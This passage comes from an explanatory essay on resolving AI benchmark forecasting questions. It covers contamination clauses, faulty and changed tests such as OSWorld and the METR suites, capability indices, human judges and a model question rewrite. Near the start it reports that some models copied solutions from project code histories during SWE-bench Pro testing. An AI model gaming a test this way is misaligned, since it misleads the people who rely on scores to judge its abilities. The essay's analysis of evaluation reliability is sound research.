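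Copying may explain some of the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' code histories. Those models could look up the answers during the test even if they hadn't seen them in training. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it prevents this by deleting each project's later history and blocking internet access.

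The faults in SWE-bench Pro are harder to correct for than those in SWE-bench Verified because they can raise or lower scores. Tests that are too strict reject good code, while tests that are too lenient accept bad code. A total score of 80% could include many errors of both kinds, and a forecaster can't tell from the total which effect is larger.

### Why contamination clauses are hard to apply

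AI Digest's clause allowed it to adjust or disqualify a contaminated score. The person applying a clause like this needs to know how many points the leak added, and proof that a leak happened doesn't establish that. AI companies generally don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for test problems. They can question a model, as OpenAI did, but a model that recalls the repair for one problem might have solved it without the leak.

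Even a developer with full access to the training data may be unable to correct a score for leaked test items. Anthropic found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test based partly on textbooks and university exams, in its own training data. Unlike with CharXiv Reasoning, it could not write enough new versions of similar difficulty to measure the effect, so it published no score. A question writer without access to the data is even less likely to work out a corrected score.

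Disqualification is a poor alternative when several companies have contaminated models. OpenAI questioned models from three companies and found signs of contamination in models from all three. Disqualifying only the record-holder would give the record to a competitor that may have benefited just as much, while disqualifying every contaminated model could leave the question without an answer. Contamination may also have inflated the starting score that forecasters saw. If so, correcting only the final score would make a year's progress look smaller than it was.

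A clause may also define contamination too narrowly. AI Digest's covered only training data. A company with access to a test could try several versions of a model on it and release the one that scored best, without training on any of its problems. Balunovic and colleagues count this as contamination, but a clause limited to training data would not cover it. Such a clause also would not cover a model that finds the answer in a project's history during the test.

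Evidence of leaked answers or faulty items also tends to arrive late. OpenAI published the audit on 23 February 2026, after AI Digest had ranked its forecasters. To reopen the question, AI Digest would have needed to know which faulty problems the record-holder had passed and why, and then choose between corrected scores that could differ by almost 15 points.

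## What happens when a test is withdrawn, revised or reported selectively?

Benchmark questions depend on evidence that outsiders control. Companies choose which tests to run and publish, and the people who maintain a test or leaderboard can change it or shut it down before a question closes. Whoever resolves the question must then find substitute evidence, estimate the result or annul the question, and that choice can change which forecasters score well.

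### The closure of Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a public register that listed the top scores on many machine-learning tests. According to Coursera, it had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. Its owner, Meta, closed it in July 2025. CodeSOTA, a site that offers a replacement, dates the closure to about 24 or 25 July in *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*. The live leaderboards disappeared, but copies of the old data are still online.

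Those copies can settle a question about a date before the closure. For later dates they give only a lower limit, because a record score can rise but not fall. If the archive already shows a score of 91%, a question about whether any system will pass 90% can still resolve yes. But the archive isn't enough to resolve a question as no, or to resolve one that asks for an exact score.

Several questions from Metaculus' Forecasting AI Progress tournament concern image-recognition records in mid-December 2026, more than 16 months after the closure. For *What will the be the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet* (2020), the median forecasts from 78 people were 91.9% for December 2024 and 93.6% for December 2026. The archive covers only the first date. A similar question about miniImageNet, which tests recognition of new kinds of object from one example each, has a median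 of 91%. Without a maintained register, Metaculus' administrators may have to search individual papers for the records.

An index built from several results is even harder to reconstruct. In Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020), 79 forecasters gave a median of 204 for December 2026. Sources already differ on the same index's value for January 2022. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021) gives 121.13, whereas Open Philanthropy's review of the tournament used 123.71. The median forecast was about 123.5, which almost matches the review's figure, but Metaculus' figure falls at roughly the 30th percentile of the forecast.

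Some questions were confusing even while the register was running. One on WikiText-103, a language-modelling test, excluded systems trained in certain ways, but the register listed some of those systems anyway. Another, on Cityscapes, a test of labelling street scenes, implied a starting record that didn't match the register. The crowd's forecast stayed below the register's top score until that question closed.

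The closure doesn't explain every late resolution. Metaculus had scheduled its MMLU question to resolve on 30 June 2025, more than three weeks before the register closed, but the question was still unresolved in November.

### A risk category that OpenAI dropped

One of the four OpenAI risk ratings in AI Digest's 2025 survey was for persuasion, the risk that AI could change people's beliefs or actions. In April 2025, three months after the survey closed, OpenAI revised its rating scheme and left persuasion out. OpenAI said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. The revision also replaced the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats with one for biological and chemical capabilities.

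OpenAI had already raised its cybersecurity and model autonomy ratings under the old scheme, so those two questions resolved yes. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the other two, on persuasion and CBRN, would resolve as ambiguous. The persuasion question did, but the organisers later resolved the CBRN question as yes. Epoch AI thought GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old standard for a high CBRN rating, which included meaningfully helping someone with basic training create a CBRN threat.

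The organisers' decision on CBRN greatly affected how good the forecasts look. The table gives Brier scores for the median forecasts, which were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, 30% for CBRN and 40% for persuasion.

| Treatment | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| CBRN yes, persuasion unscored (the final decision) | 0.26 |
| Both unscored (the plan in May) | 0.14 |
| CBRN yes, persuasion no | 0.23 |
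| CBRN yes, persuasion yes | 0.28 |

The median forecasts look well informed under the May plan and slightly worse than a coin toss under the final decision. The wording of the CBRN question was about whether OpenAI would report a high CBRN score, and OpenAI had stopped giving scores for that category. Resolving the question as yes makes sense if it was meant to be about what AI could do.

As of July 2026, Metaculus had not resolved its copies of the CBRN and persuasion questions. The CBRN copy, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, had a forecast of 10%, and the persuasion copy had a forecast of 15%. Metaculus had resolved its copy of the autonomy question as yes. A forecaster who entered the same CBRN probability on AI Digest and Metaculus would have a score only from AI Digest.

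### Two versions of OSWorld

OSWorld's tasks are everyday jobs on a Linux computer, such as copying two slides in a presentation, and a program checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. Epoch AI's review of the test explains why scores from different dates are hard to compare. In July 2025 the developers released OSWorld-Verified, which changed most of the tasks, and they have since altered about 10% of the instructions. About a tenth of the tasks also rely on live websites. In one, the system must find the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor, and the grading program looks for particular elements at fixed places in the page's code, so no system could pass the task if TripAdvisor redesigned the page.

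A comment on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* compares scores on the two versions.

| System | Original | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26–28% | 35.6–35.8% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent, up to 50 steps | 32.6% | about 31% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent, up to 100 steps | 36% | about 31% |

Claude's score rose by 8 to 10 points and the OpenAI agent's fell, so no single correction converts scores from one version to the other. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review of that scenario's predictions, used OSWorld-Verified to grade a forecast about the original test. After a reader pointed this out, the review acknowledged the difference but maintained that the versions were interchangeable for its purposes. That is doubtful for the systems in the table, though the gap may be smaller for newer ones.

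Survey respondents had made their forecasts before the new version existed. On the Manifold page, Eli Lifland said the question should resolve by his best estimate of the result on the original test. He planned to ask the test's developers for a score and, if they had none, to use his best guess or annul the question. AI Digest eventually gave a score. One trader concluded from the criteria and comments that OSWorld-Verified results counted.

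After publishing its review, Epoch AI added a correction that changed the survey's result from 66.3% to 72.6%. The Manifold market, which used AI Digest as its source, resolved on 17 January to the range from 70% to 80%. With the earlier figure, traders who had bought the range below would have won instead.

The correction also put AI 0.2 points above the human score of 72.4%, which came from computer-science students on the original tasks. A lead that small means little when the tasks have changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives AI's score as 66.3% and describes AI as within six points of human performance.

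Changing the answer may also change how well calibrated the forecasters appear. Respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and Epoch AI reports that 85.8% of the 127 valid ranges for OSWorld contained it. If Epoch AI used 66.3% as the answer, changing it to 72.6% would turn any range that included 66.3% but ended below 72.6% into a miss.

METR's changes to its task suite have a similar effect on forecasts of time horizons. In her January forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even her median of 24 hours. She expected the new tasks to change the mix somewhat but didn't try to account for that. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to bound accurately, "but probably around 40 hours in 'reality'". METR's publications may never show whether 40 hours was right, though they can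 show whether the horizon became too long to measure.

### Scores that companies don't publish

A question about the best score by some date is in practice about the best published score, and the two can differ for months. One forecaster who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT skipped the MMLU questions because they had learned GPT-4's result long before the public did. Sometimes there is no result to publish because nobody has run the test.

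The 2025 RE-Bench question specified "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", but AI Digest resolved it with Gemini 3 Pro's average of 1.13 on five of them. In their May update, the organisers had already used a five-task score for OpenAI's o4-mini, which they estimated from a graph.

If a and b are the scores that Gemini 3 Pro would have had on the other two tasks, its average on all seven would be

(5 × 1.13 + a + b) / 7

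If each missing task is given a score of 0.5, the average falls to 0.95. If each is given 1.25, the maximum on the task with the lowest ceiling, the average rises to 1.16. An average of 0.95 would have changed the winning range on Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* from 1.0–1.2 to 0.8–1.0. The highest possible average also depends on which tasks are included. It is about 1.82 for all seven and ranges from 1.54 to 2.03 for sets of five.

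Testing other models could have raised the record but not lowered it. A higher record might have helped Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. According to the AI Futures Project, this was their worst question relative to other forecasters because their forecasts were high.

AI Digest's Cybench question specified the benchmark's original 40 tasks, but Anthropic ran only 39. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82%. With the last task included, its score would have been 80% or 82.5%, a trivial difference given that the median forecast was off by 20 points.

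A score that the organisers overlooked may have had a larger effect. They told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, because they didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median forecast was 62%, a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

Starting and final scores can also come from different testers. The survey's starting figure for FrontierMath was o3's score of about 24% in OpenAI's own tests, but AI Digest used Epoch AI's measurements for the final score of 40.7%. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. Respondents forecast 40%, a gain of 16 points over OpenAI's figure. The same gain over Epoch AI's figure would have given a forecast of about 35%, so the apparent accuracy of the 40% forecast depended partly on the mismatch between the two measurements.

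A Manifold market about the leading AI system had a similar problem. In November 2025, its creator was unsure whether to use Epoch AI's independent test, which gave systems weaker supporting software, or the highest reported score. The creator said someone uninvolved would make the choice if the leader remained unclear.

### Repeated attempts and calculators

Letting a system try a task several times and counting only its best attempt can greatly increase its score. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

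1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system has a 40% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. The gain on a real test is usually smaller, because a system tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

AI Digest based its rule on what human testers had been able to do. It allowed the best of several attempts on RE-Bench because the human testers could also see their scores as they worked. The starting record of 0.61 came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best result in 128 half-hour attempts at each task. On OSWorld, people had apparently had one attempt and no access to the grading program, so AI Digest ruled out using grades to choose a system's best attempt.

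One trader on Manifold checked whether this rule excluded an OSWorld leaderboard entry with a setting of ten. The trader argued that the entry was eligible because the system explored branches from a shared plan, completed only one and never received a grade. The last point is the strongest because the rule was aimed at systems that use the grading program to select an answer. A person could also pick among ten ideas using their own judgement, as this kind of system does.

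The survey's cost limit, a human's wages for the same task, would be a better reason to exclude such an entry. People took a median of about two minutes on OSWorld tasks, or about $1 of work at $30 an hour. Ten runs of up to 100 steps each could cost more than that. Another trader had noticed that the developers of CoAct-1, an earlier system that scored 60.76%, didn't report its cost, so an outsider couldn't easily check whether it qualified.

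The dispute over MATH was about whether scores achieved with tools should count. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The record two months earlier had been 69.6%. A reader of Steinhardt's results asked whether the new score counted, and someone involved in creating the benchmark said it did not. Many competitions ban calculators, and the human scores for MATH came from people without them. A system that can run code can also solve some problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which is a poor test of mathematical reasoning.

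Another reader thought the ban was artificial, since a language model could in theory contain its own calculator and a program runs on the same kind of hardware as the model. The reply was that exams also ban calculators without banning mental arithmetic. Both positions are reasonable, because the defense of the ban concerns a model's reasoning and the objection concerns what a complete system can do. The benchmark's defender was happy to allow calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams its questions come from permit them.

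But the ban on code came from an early 2022 comment under Barnett's (2021) question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and the later Metaculus question seems to have had no such restriction. A forecaster who read only the later question could reasonably have expected code to count.

The disputed score came too late to affect the contest's June 2023 result. It also didn't decide Barnett's question, which Metaculus resolved on 1 January 2025 at 94.8%, against a community forecast of 95%. The dispute would have mattered for a question with a deadline soon after August 2023. If no other system had broken the record by then, allowing code would have raised the answer by nearly 15 points.

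### How often do questions end without an answer?

Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%. The figure covers all subjects, so the rate for AI questions could differ. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, one of 11 forecasts (9%) went unscored. Under the plan from May, two (18%) would have gone unscored.

Missing data is a common cause in other fields too. Bosse and colleagues had an expert forecaster check 100 of the 1,499 questions that their AI system wrote. The expert judged that three should have been annulled, all because the data was unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of data for one, and the sources named in the other two didn't publish the required figures. Starting from the assumption that every annulment rate is equally likely, the researchers estimated a rate of

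(3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%

with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

The automated resolver identified only one of those three cases. Across the full set it annulled five questions, or 0.3%, whereas a rate of 3.9% would imply about 58. The tiebreaker, Claude Opus 4.5, made all five annulments. The Gemini 3 Pro agents would have annulled none, partly because they tended to rely on search-result snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. A low annulment rate can therefore mean that a resolver is accepting bad evidence.

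Annulments can also bias the overall record if fast progress makes a test more likely to be dropped. Suppose 100 questions ask whether AI will reach a given score on a test, and forecasters correctly give each a 50% chance. AI reaches the score in 50 cases, but ten of those questions are annulled because developers have moved on to harder tests. Only 40 of the remaining 90 questions, or 44%, resolve yes, so the forecasters wrongly appear to have overestimated AI.

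## How can a benchmark question be written so that it can still be resolved?

A question writer can name a replacement test in advance, use an index built from many tests, choose a test with private or newly written problems, or appoint people to decide the answer. Each method handles only some of the ways a test can fail, which include saturating, having leaked or faulty problems, and changing or disappearing before the question closes. Every method still requires someone to make a judgement.

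### Successor clauses

A successor clause in the resolution criteria specifies which test or version replaces the named one. AI Digest's 2026 survey included one in a question about how quickly the METR time horizon is doubling. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* reproduces the criteria. A new METR suite can be used to resolve the question if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length".

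To find the answer, the resolver lists the systems that set a new record when they came out, keeps those from the 12 months up to the latest record, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons. Then

doubling time = ln 2 / slope

A line fitted through several systems' results depends less on one noisy measurement than the final record does, and it can still resolve the question if METR stops publishing. A commenter on the Manifold page calculated that if METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, the seven record-setting systems of the previous year would have given a doubling time of 3.7 months.

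AI Digest soon needed the clause. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, and METR released its enlarged suite four days later. The new suite kept most of the old tasks, but METR thinks its mix of difficulty is probably slightly different. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days (3.6 months) on the old suite and 89 days (2.9 months) on the new one. AI Digest's question offers answers in half-month ranges, so a drop from 3.6 to 2.9 months would skip a whole range. The question's own answer would have moved by a different amount, because it uses only 12 months of data.

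An obvious way to check whether two suites are comparable is to run the same systems on both. When METR did this, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only 11%, but GPT-5's rose by 55%. A resolver who looked only at Opus 4.5 would call the suites comparable, but might not after looking at GPT-5. The testing software also matters. When METR switched to a different program and ran the same old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Those changes are within the margins of error, but a resolver couldn't use a clause about task difficulty to decide how to treat them.

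METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, is a harder case. According to Newsroom America, it added tasks that were far longer than those in the original suite and others that were more open-ended. The old suite has no 100-hour tasks, so nobody can check whether the new ones are comparable "at the same horizon length". If AI systems are weaker at open-ended work, adding such tasks would also lower their horizons for reasons unrelated to length.

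In January, METR had already acknowledged that it had not precisely defined the range of tasks its suite draws from, so reasonable people could extend the suite differently and find different trends. For example, all the suite's tasks were self-contained, whereas most work that takes a person months involves other people.

Eli Lifland, who has the final say on AI Digest's question, could reasonably accept or reject the November suite. Accepting it seems better, because the old suite is unreliable above 16 hours. But unless METR has also measured the year's earlier record-holders on the new tasks, the resulting doubling time will reflect the change of test as well as progress in AI.

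A clause about suites also doesn't cover changes of method. In March 2026 METR reported that it had fixed a mistake in its curve fitting. The fix cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. Suppose the record grows eightfold in a year, doubling every four months. If a correction lowers only the last figure by 20%, the growth becomes 6.4-fold and the doubling time, calculated from the first and last records, rises to about 4.5 months. The criteria therefore need to specify which version of the method counts, or require all the figures to come from the same version.

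Writers can reduce the problem by asking about the doubling time, which ErnestScribbler found much more robust than the horizon. A systematic error in human task times, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even a 10% change in a four-month doubling time is 0.4 months, most of the width of one AI Digest answer range. At one point Manifold traders gave each of the four fastest ranges a 17% or 18% chance, so a small change of method could easily decide who wins.

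Asking for a higher success rate is a less promising way to avoid saturation. A 99% horizon would be much shorter than a 50% one, so the suite would seem to have plenty of harder tasks left. But METR estimated that measuring it would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If faulty tasks capped every system's success rate at 98%, every system's 99% horizon would be zero.

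### Capability indices

A capability index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, so a question about it can still be resolved if any one benchmark drops out. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which the ECI applies to newer data and reports in different units.

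The method resembles comparing pupils who sat different exams. If enough pupils sat both of two exams, their results show how much harder one was than the other, and that makes it possible to compare pupils who sat only one. The equation for the score of an AI system on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. A program searched for the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, using no information about when a system came out or how much computing power went into it.

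The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving Winogrande, the test of ambiguous pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The table shows how the equation works. The first three capability values come from the paper. The harder test and the new system are invented. The test has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

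| System | Capability | Predicted Winogrande score | Predicted score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |
| New system | 2.85 | 95% | 80% |

Suppose the new system has been tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 80%. The natural logarithm of its odds of success is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Dividing by the slope gives 0.35, and adding the difficulty gives a capability of 2.85. This puts the system on the same scale as GPT-4, although it has never been tested on Winogrande. In practice, Ho and colleagues left out systems with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since one unusual score could badly distort their estimated capability.

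The table also shows why saturation is less of a problem for an index. Winogrande barely separates GPT-5 from the new system, so the index distinguishes them mostly by their results on the harder test. Epoch AI has to keep adding hard tests for this to continue, but Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few systems have yet done well on them. As results come in, a new fit may change the estimated difficulty of a test and the estimated capability of every system that took it. A question should therefore take its starting and final scores from the same dated release of the index.

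An index makes some new questions possible, such as whether progress has sped up. The best systems' capability had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues found that the rate increased around April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. That is 1.95 times as fast, so a question asking whether the rate had doubled would have narrowly resolved no. When they tested their procedure for detecting such changes on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time, which is far too often for a yes-or-no question to rely on the procedure alone.

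The main cost of an index is that its scores are hard to interpret. Most people can picture an AI system repairing a piece of software in an afternoon, but few know what a capability of 2.85 means. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing the score with familiar systems, or converting it into a METR time horizon:

50% horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, between METR's estimates from its old and enlarged task suites. It accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon among the systems compared. It also magnifies small errors in the capability score, since adding 0.1 to the score lengthens the horizon by 45%.

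Ajeya Cotra converted an index forecast into a benchmark score. In January 2026 she predicted a top ECI of 169 by the end of the year, up from 154. She estimated this corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath's main set, but expected the actual score to be closer to 80% because progress usually slows as a test saturates.

Converting an index score into a task length can mislead people about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from the ECI with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the influential charts are wrong, but a large gap is to be expected even if the index measures test performance well, because work inside a company is much messier than METR's tasks. The comparison is a good reason not to describe an index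 score as a length of office work.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. A rise from 1.6 to 2.1 on the index need not be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 2.1 to 2.6. Fithian found the same problem in the time horizon, where some tenfold increases are much easier than others. A question about an index can still be resolved, but a steady rise in the index doesn't establish that AI is improving steadily.

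A single index score also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The choice of tests and the way they are divided therefore affect which system ranks first. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count roughly twice as much. Any leaked answers or faulty items in the tests also affect the index, and it depends on one organisation continuing to publish it.

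### Private and renewed tests

Keeping a test's problems private stops developers from training on them by accident, but it also means outsiders can't check them for errors like those in FrontierMath. The resolution criteria also need to define "private" by specifying who may see the problems and who may see the answers, since OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's answers.

A question can use the score on a holdout set that no developer has seen, but such sets are usually small; FrontierMath's has 50 problems. For a system that solves half of them, the 95% margin of error from the choice of problems is about 14 percentage points either way, which is larger than a year's progress on some tests.

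Tests that are regularly renewed protect better against leaks. A question written in December 2026 can name the 2027 AIME, the American school mathematics contest, before its 30 problems are public. If only systems released before the contest are eligible, none of them can have trained on the published problems or on answers posted afterwards. Some of the problems may still resemble ones already online, as the MathArena researchers found with the 2025 contest, but that is a much smaller leak than having the whole test in the training data.

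However, contests vary in difficulty from year to year, so a system's score might fall from 85% to 80% because the paper was harder. With only thirty problems, a score of 80% also has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. A question writer can partly correct for difficulty by setting the threshold relative to human contestants. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 tournament when it asked about gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The olympiad sets the cutoff for gold after seeing the year's results, so that about one contestant in 12 receives it, and a harder paper usually lowers the cutoff.

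Even a benchmark with new problems each year can saturate, because the new problems are about as hard as the old ones. At the 2025 olympiad, AI systems reached gold-medal standard without solving the hardest problem, and in 2026 they solved that year's hardest problem too. A question about gold at the 2027 olympiad would be easy to resolve, but forecasters would learn almost nothing from it.

### Human judges

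A resolution council is a person or small group that the question writer appoints to decide the answer, either in every case or only when the written rules do not settle it. AI Digest relies on one person, Lifland. A single judge is quick and can explain the decision, but may be wrong, biased or unavailable when the question is due to be resolved.

More judges help if they make different mistakes. If each of three judges has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

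0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If all three judges read the same misleading news story, their majority is no more reliable than one of them. Forecasters must also predict how the judges will rule, so someone who knows that a judge takes a strict view of contamination has an advantage over someone who knows only about AI.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, uses its own members as judges. A question in its first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outperform any human software engineer. Members forecast what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The institute can therefore reward accuracy on a broad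 question that no benchmark could settle.

In November 2025, the institute announced that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. Critics objected that the experts had forecast shares of a vote, which are not probabilities. Experts with very different views about 2030 can forecast the same share. Suppose one member is certain that the panel will split 50% for moderate, 27% for slow and 23% for rapid. She answers 23% for rapid, though she sees no chance that rapid will win. Another member sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will vote for rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. He also answers 23% if he reports the average share he expects.

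One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the figures as probabilities. He argued that asking panel members to predict each other's conclusions could draw on the wisdom of crowds, but agreed that the summary should have said "best matching". By 2 December the institute had changed the report to give 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. It corrected its announcement in the same way.

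The correction was right, but it can't recover the experts' probabilities because the survey didn't collect them. LEAP avoided this problem in its later AGI question by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. A writer who uses a panel can do the same by asking how likely each scenario is to get the most votes.

People in the argument also read the same scenario differently. One critic thought the slow scenario was close to AGI or already there, and complained that respondents who expected less had no lower option. The author who had defended the figures replied, without speaking for the institute, that "best matching" covered those respondents, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. If members still disagree this much in 2030, the vote will depend partly on how they read the descriptions, and perhaps also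 on who is still on the panel.

### A weak question rewritten

The question "How long will the METR time horizon be at the end of 2027?" doesn't specify a success rate, a task suite or which systems count, and it has no provision for METR changing its test. A fuller version might read as follows.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | What will be the longest 80% time horizon, in hours, of any AI system that its developer releases to the public by 31 December 2027? |
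| Source | METR's public time-horizon page, or a METR report if the page has no figure. Estimates from developers and news outlets don't count. |
| Date | The resolver uses the figures that METR shows on 31 March 2028. Later corrections don't change the answer. |
| Version | The task suite and fitting method behind METR's update of 20 November 2026. If METR fixes a mistake in the method before the evidence date, the corrected figures count. |
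| Permitted tools | Whatever tools METR gives the system in its standard test. The resolver makes no separate check of cost. |
| Attempts | METR's success rate across all its runs counts. A result from picking the best run doesn't. |
| Contamination | If METR states that leaked tasks or exploited scoring flaws raised a horizon, METR's corrected figure counts. If METR gives none, the resolver leaves that system out. |
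| Upper limit | If METR reports that an eligible horizon is too long to measure, the answer is "above" the longest value that METR considers reliable. |
| Successor | A new METR suite counts only if METR reports 80% horizons on both suites for at least three systems. The resolver takes the three with the longest old-suite horizons, finds each one's ratio of new to old, and divides new-suite results by the middle ratio. |
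| Fallback | If METR publishes no usable figure, three judges each estimate the answer and the middle estimate counts. The writer names them before the question opens, and they may not forecast on it. If the highest estimate is more than four times the lowest, the platform annuls the question. |

The question uses the 80% horizon because it is less vulnerable to saturation than the 50% horizon. The three-month gap before the evidence date gives METR time to run systems released in December on each task its usual six times. AI Digest's 2026 question instead lets the resolver decide whether to include late measurements, which is more flexible but harder to predict.

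A fixed evidence date would also have prevented confusion over OSWorld, where Epoch AI published one result for the 2025 survey and later replaced it with a higher one. The drawback is that a mistake found in April 2028 would not be corrected.

The successor rule replaces the word "comparable" with a calculation. METR's January 2026 revision illustrates this, using 50% horizons because those are the ones METR compared. The three systems with the longest horizons in that comparison were Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and o3, whose horizons on the enlarged suite were 1.11, 1.55 and 1.29 times their horizons on the old one. Dividing Opus 4.6's 12 hours on the enlarged suite by the middle ratio, 1.29, would give 9.3 hours on the old scale. The other two ratios would give 10.8 and 7.7 hours, so the rule makes the answer predictable but leaves an error of about a sixth in either direction.

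The rewritten question drops AI Digest's cost limit. That limit is fairer to human workers but takes much more effort to apply, because the resolver has to rank the tasks by what people would charge for them. If the AI system solves 60% of the tasks, its limit is the total price of the cheapest 60%, plus the highest of those prices again for each unsolved task. For example, if ten tasks cost $10, $20 and so on up to $100, a system that solved six could spend $210 plus four times $60, or $450 in total. METR doesn't routinely publish the figures needed for this calculation.

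The question could still fail in several ways. METR may not test the strongest system. In August 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. Leaks and faulty tasks that METR misses would still affect the answer. The judges might all make the same mistake, or disagree so much that the platform has to annul the question.

Saturation could also make the answer correct but uninformative. If METR could not measure above 60 hours, a forecaster who expected 70 hours and one who expected 2,000 could both get full credit for "above 60". Some forecasters will also read only the first row of the table, as many probably do with the AGI questions, and feel cheated when the result depends on a different row.
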